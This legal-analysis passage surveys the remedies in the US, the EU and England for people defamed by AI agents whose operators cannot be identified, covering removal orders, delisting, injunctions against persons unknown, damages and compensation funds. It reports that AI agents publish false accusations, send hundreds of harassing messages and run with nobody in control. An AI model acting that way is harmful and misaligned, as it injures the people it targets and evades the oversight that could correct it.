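California's Supreme Court overturned the order against Yelp by four votes to three in 2018. Three justices in the majority relied on Section 230, reasoning that Hassell was trying to get indirectly what the statute would have barred if she had sued Yelp. The fourth, Justice Leondra Kruger, reasoned mainly that the trial court could not bind Yelp to the result of a case in which it had no meaningful chance to take part. Goldman (2018), in *The California Supreme Court Didn’t Ruin Section 230 (Today)*, notes that she also agreed with much of the Section 230 argument but left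 room for other kinds of removal order. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in January 2019, according to the law firm Proskauer.

The dissenting justices objected that the ruling left victims without a remedy. Goldman replied that Hassell had not yet tried to enforce the order against Bird herself. The nurse has no identified defendant against whom she could enforce an order, so the dissenters' objection is much stronger in her case.

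A judgment could still help the victim. Goldman reports that most online services remove material once a court has found it defamatory, even though they don't have to. But hosts have reason to be cautious, because nobody argues the other side in a default case and people have sent hosts forged court orders.

### Section 13 in England

Under section 13 of the Defamation Act 2013, an English court that has given judgment for a claimant can order a website's operator to remove the defamatory statement, even if the claimant did not sue the website. California's Supreme Court refused to recognise such a power. The official notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* (2013) explain that authors cannot always remove the material themselves.

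*Section 13 order made against Google LLC* (Groppo, 2021) describes a case very close to the nurse's. Three articles on a free Google blog accused a politics professor of rape and sexual assault. The blogger ignored his letters, and the company that provided the blogger's encrypted email address did not answer questions about who owned the address. The professor sued "persons unknown" and won a default judgment. In July 2021, about 15 months after the last article, Mr Justice Saini found the accusations entirely false, awarded £70,000 and ordered Google to take down the whole site. He thought nothing else was likely to protect the professor effectively against someone who stayed anonymous.

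The ruling in *Blackledge v Persons Unknown* supports treating a free host as the "operator" of a blog it stores, although Google did not attend to argue the point. Harker, in *Section 13 of the Defamation Act 2013 removal orders against non parties* (2021), knew of only one earlier order. A victim must also seek the order against a company that can remove the material. Lancefield explains in *How the courts treat online defamation* that in 2025 the High Court refused an order against Porkbun, which had only registered a site's web address and could not delete its content.

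The claimant also has to get the claim to the unknown defendant. In *Chirkunov v Persons Unknown* (2024), a businessman sued in the High Court over articles on two anonymous websites and asked to serve the claim by email. The court refused permission to serve it abroad and found no evidence of effective communication with either email address. If an AI agent answered the email itself, its reply would show that the address worked, but not that any human had seen the claim. No court appears to have decided whether such a reply is enough.

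### Search results and erasure

If the page stays up, the nurse can try to make it harder to find. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's top court held that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their own name (delisting). The request goes to the search company, so the nurse doesn't need to know who operates the agent.

The same court made this easier for victims of false accusations in *TU and RE v Google* (2022). A search engine must delist a page if the person it concerns proves that a significant part of the information is manifestly inaccurate, even without first winning a case against the author. The hospital's letter should be enough proof for the nurse. Shambaugh would probably fail, because he could not easily prove that speculation about his motives was inaccurate. The search engine normally has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex.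 The UK kept the same right after leaving the EU.

Delisting leaves the page online. Someone who searches for the hospital and "morphine" may still find it, and EU law doesn't require search engines to remove the page from results shown outside the EU. The United States has no general right to delisting.

Erasure removes the information at its source. The GDPR puts the duty to erase on the data's controller. The operator is probably a controller, but the nurse can't find them. The host may also be one if courts extend *Russmedia* to ordinary hosting, but it could still rely on an exception for freedom of expression. In *Chirkunov*, the claimant asked for erasure, but the judge doubted that an order would have any practical value unless the claimant could identify who ran the sites.

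### Why defamation has no 48-hour rule

The United States has one law that requires fast removal regardless of who posted the material, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. Platforms must remove an intimate image, including a realistic AI-generated one, within 48 hours of a valid report that the person shown did not consent to its publication. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a reporting process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

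The nurse has no right to fast removal of the false claim that she stole morphine, though she would have one if the agent had posted a fake nude image of her.

One reason for the difference is that a moderator can usually see whether an image is intimate, but can't tell from a web page whether someone stole drugs. Accusations of wrongdoing are also often true and important, and a politician could use a 48-hour rule to suppress an accurate report just before an election. Digital-rights groups criticised even the Take It Down Act for doing too little to deter false takedown requests.

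These objections are much weaker if the deadline starts only after a judge has examined the evidence and found the statement false. Congress could require hosts to obey such a finding even if the author never appeared in court. It would have to exclude ordinary default judgments, in which the judge may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. It would also have to give hosts a way to check that an order was genuine. This would give American victims a remedy close to the one in section 13.

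### Correcting the record

Removing a page doesn't change the minds of people who have already read it. English courts can order a losing defendant to publish a summary of the judgment, but this doesn't help when the defendant can't be found. An American law that required hosts to publish corrections would face a constitutional challenge. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised.

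The judgment may be the best correction a victim can get. According to Simkins' *Professor wins £70,000 libel damages against unidentified blogger*, the judge in *Blackledge* intended the size of the award to signal that the allegations were totally false. The professor can show that finding to an employer even if he never collects the damages.

Victims can also publish their own account. This worked for Shambaugh, whose posts became the main source on the incident. But he had an unusual story and could write about it well. The nurse would have to repeat the accusation to deny it, and might spread it to people who had never seen the agent's page.

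### Stopping an agent that nobody controls

Blocking an agent's GitHub account can stop the agent from contacting a maintainer there. The agent could still write about her elsewhere or use a new account, although GitHub forbids creating accounts to evade its moderators. A model provider could also cut off the agent's access, but the victim would have to find out which provider it used.

English courts can issue an injunction against "persons unknown" and describe them in the order by what they have done. In the High Court's *BBG -v- Persons Unknown (anonymity order)* (2024), the defendants were the people responsible for contacting the claimant from a list of names and phone numbers. The maintainer who received 400 messages could describe the sender by the accounts the agent used.

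The nurse would find a quick injunction harder to get. Under a rule from *Bonnard v Perryman* (1891), English judges rarely restrain an alleged libel before trial if the defendant might prove it true. RPC's *Take 10* (2026) covers a case in which a court applied the rule to protect a customer's critical reviews. The rule may matter less if nobody defends the page about the nurse, but the judge would still hear only her side.

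Courts also limit claims against people the claimant can't reach. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), the UK Supreme Court refused to let Bianca Cameron sue an unnamed hit-and-run driver because she had no way to notify the driver of the claim. Judges have since disagreed about whether to grant final relief in such cases. HSF Kramer's *Mooij summary judgment against persons unknown* describes one judge who refused it against unidentifiable cryptocurrency fraudsters in 2023 and another who granted it in a similar case in 2024.

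An injunction could bind the agent's operator once they knew about it, but it can't bind the agent itself. The penalties for disobeying an injunction, as listed in the order in *HSX -v- persons unknown and others* (2026), are prison, a fine or the seizure of assets, and none of these can be imposed on software. If the operator has abandoned the agent and never learns of the injunction, nobody has knowingly disobeyed it.

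A court might also hesitate to order an unknown person to do something they can't do. Mr Justice Warby had this concern when a law firm asked him to order unnamed defendants to remove web pages about it, but he made the order because of how the claim defined the defendants, according to Legal Futures' *Judge orders removal of defamatory references to law firm*. The nurse could define her defendant as "whoever controls the agent", but there might be no such person.

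In 2023 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that injunctions can also bind "newcomers", people nobody could identify when the court made the order. Lanzkron, in *Supreme Court confirms availability of courts to grant “newcomer” injunctions*, notes that such an order could apply to anyone in the world. It might help against people who copied the accusation, but it could not bind the AI agent itself, because a newcomer must be a person. The case concerned unauthorised camps on public land, so a court might not extend it to speech.

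These injunctions are most useful for their effect on other companies. English orders usually warn that anyone who knows about the order and helps someone breach it may also be in contempt. This may be why companies seek injunctions against hackers who are unlikely to obey. Bristows' *Ransomware injunctions* describes one that the High Court extended in March 2026 against unknown attackers who had stolen a company's data. But foreign publishers can ignore such orders. The healthcare company HCRG obtained one in 2025 after a ransomware attack, and its lawyers sent it to DataBreaches.net, an American news site that had reported on the theft, but the site refused to remove its articles.

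An agent that received a court order by email might delete the page. The agent MJ Rathbun, for example, read responses to its posts and apologised within about a day. A polite complaint might work just as well, and the court could do nothing to the agent if it refused to comply.

Courts in the EU can instead order the host to remove the material. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), which an Austrian politician brought over an insulting post, the EU's top court held that national courts may order a host to remove identical copies of unlawful material, and versions so similar that the host need not make its own legal assessment. This would help if the agent kept reposting the page on one service, but the nurse would need another order if the agent moved to a different host.

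### Money without a defendant

A court can award damages against an unknown person, but the victim can't collect them. The National Law Review's *A Shot in The Dark* says that libel damages rarely justify the legal costs, especially when the defendant is unknown.

A default judgment can become valuable if someone later identifies the defendant. Neil and Donna Sands, the couple in *Sands v Bond* (High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland, 2026), sued the unknown operators of the gossip site Tattle Life in June 2023. They sent the claim to the site's Hotmail address, and nobody responded. A judge awarded them £150,000 each that December. A year later they obtained an order freezing up to £1.8 million of the operators' assets, to cover the damages and £1.5 million in legal costs. Few victims could spend five times their damages on legal costs before collecting anything.

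The site's founder later asked the court to throw out the case. The emailed link to the claim had expired after 30 days, and there was no evidence that anyone had opened it. The couple's investigators had also connected him to the site in a report written before the first hearing, but the evidence for that hearing did not mention it. Claimants who ask for orders in a defendant's absence must tell the judge about any suspects, or they risk losing those orders.

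With a compensation fund, a victim would not need a defendant. British motor insurers finance one such fund, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of untraced drivers, and Cameron could have claimed from it. Existing funds for crime victims would rarely help the nurse because they mainly cover violent crime.

Model providers could finance a similar fund for people harmed by untraceable agents. If it paid 1,000 victims a year $20,000 each, it would need $20 million annually plus running costs, which the largest AI companies could easily afford. Deciding who qualified would be much harder. The Motor Insurers' Bureau can check medical records and a damaged car, but this fund would have to decide whether an accusation was false when nobody was defending it. Someone could also have an agent publish lies about them and then claim the money. The fund would also find it hard to justify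 paying victims of agents but not victims of anonymous humans. A fund that covered only legal help and counselling, whether the author was an agent or a human, would largely avoid the last two problems.

Some insurers sell households cover for cyberbullying, which can pay for counselling, lost income and help repairing an online reputation. The cover doesn't depend on finding the attacker, but it helps only people who bought it beforehand.

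### Remedies by jurisdiction

The times below are estimates unless the law sets a deadline.

| Jurisdiction | Remedy | Legal basis | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Removal by the host | Host's own rules | Days or weeks | The host may refuse |
| United States | Removal of an intimate image | Take It Down Act | 48 hours | Doesn't cover written accusations |
| United States | Judgment to show the host | Defamation suit against a Doe | Months or longer | Serving the defendant, and the host can ignore the judgment |
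| EU | Removal by the host | Digital Services Act | Days or weeks | The illegality must be clear from the complaint |
| EU | Delisting | GDPR | One to three months | The page stays online |
| EU | Order against the host | National law | Weeks or months | The agent can move to another host |
| England | Removal after a complaint | Defamation Act 2013, section 5 | About nine days | The agent can reply with invented details |
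| England | Removal order | Defamation Act 2013, section 13 | A year or more | Needs a judgment first, and a foreign host may not obey |
| England | Injunction against persons unknown | Harassment law and the court's general powers | Days, if urgent | There may be nobody to punish |
| England | Delisting | UK GDPR | One to three months | The page stays online |
| All three | Damages | Defamation law | Months or years | Nobody to collect from |
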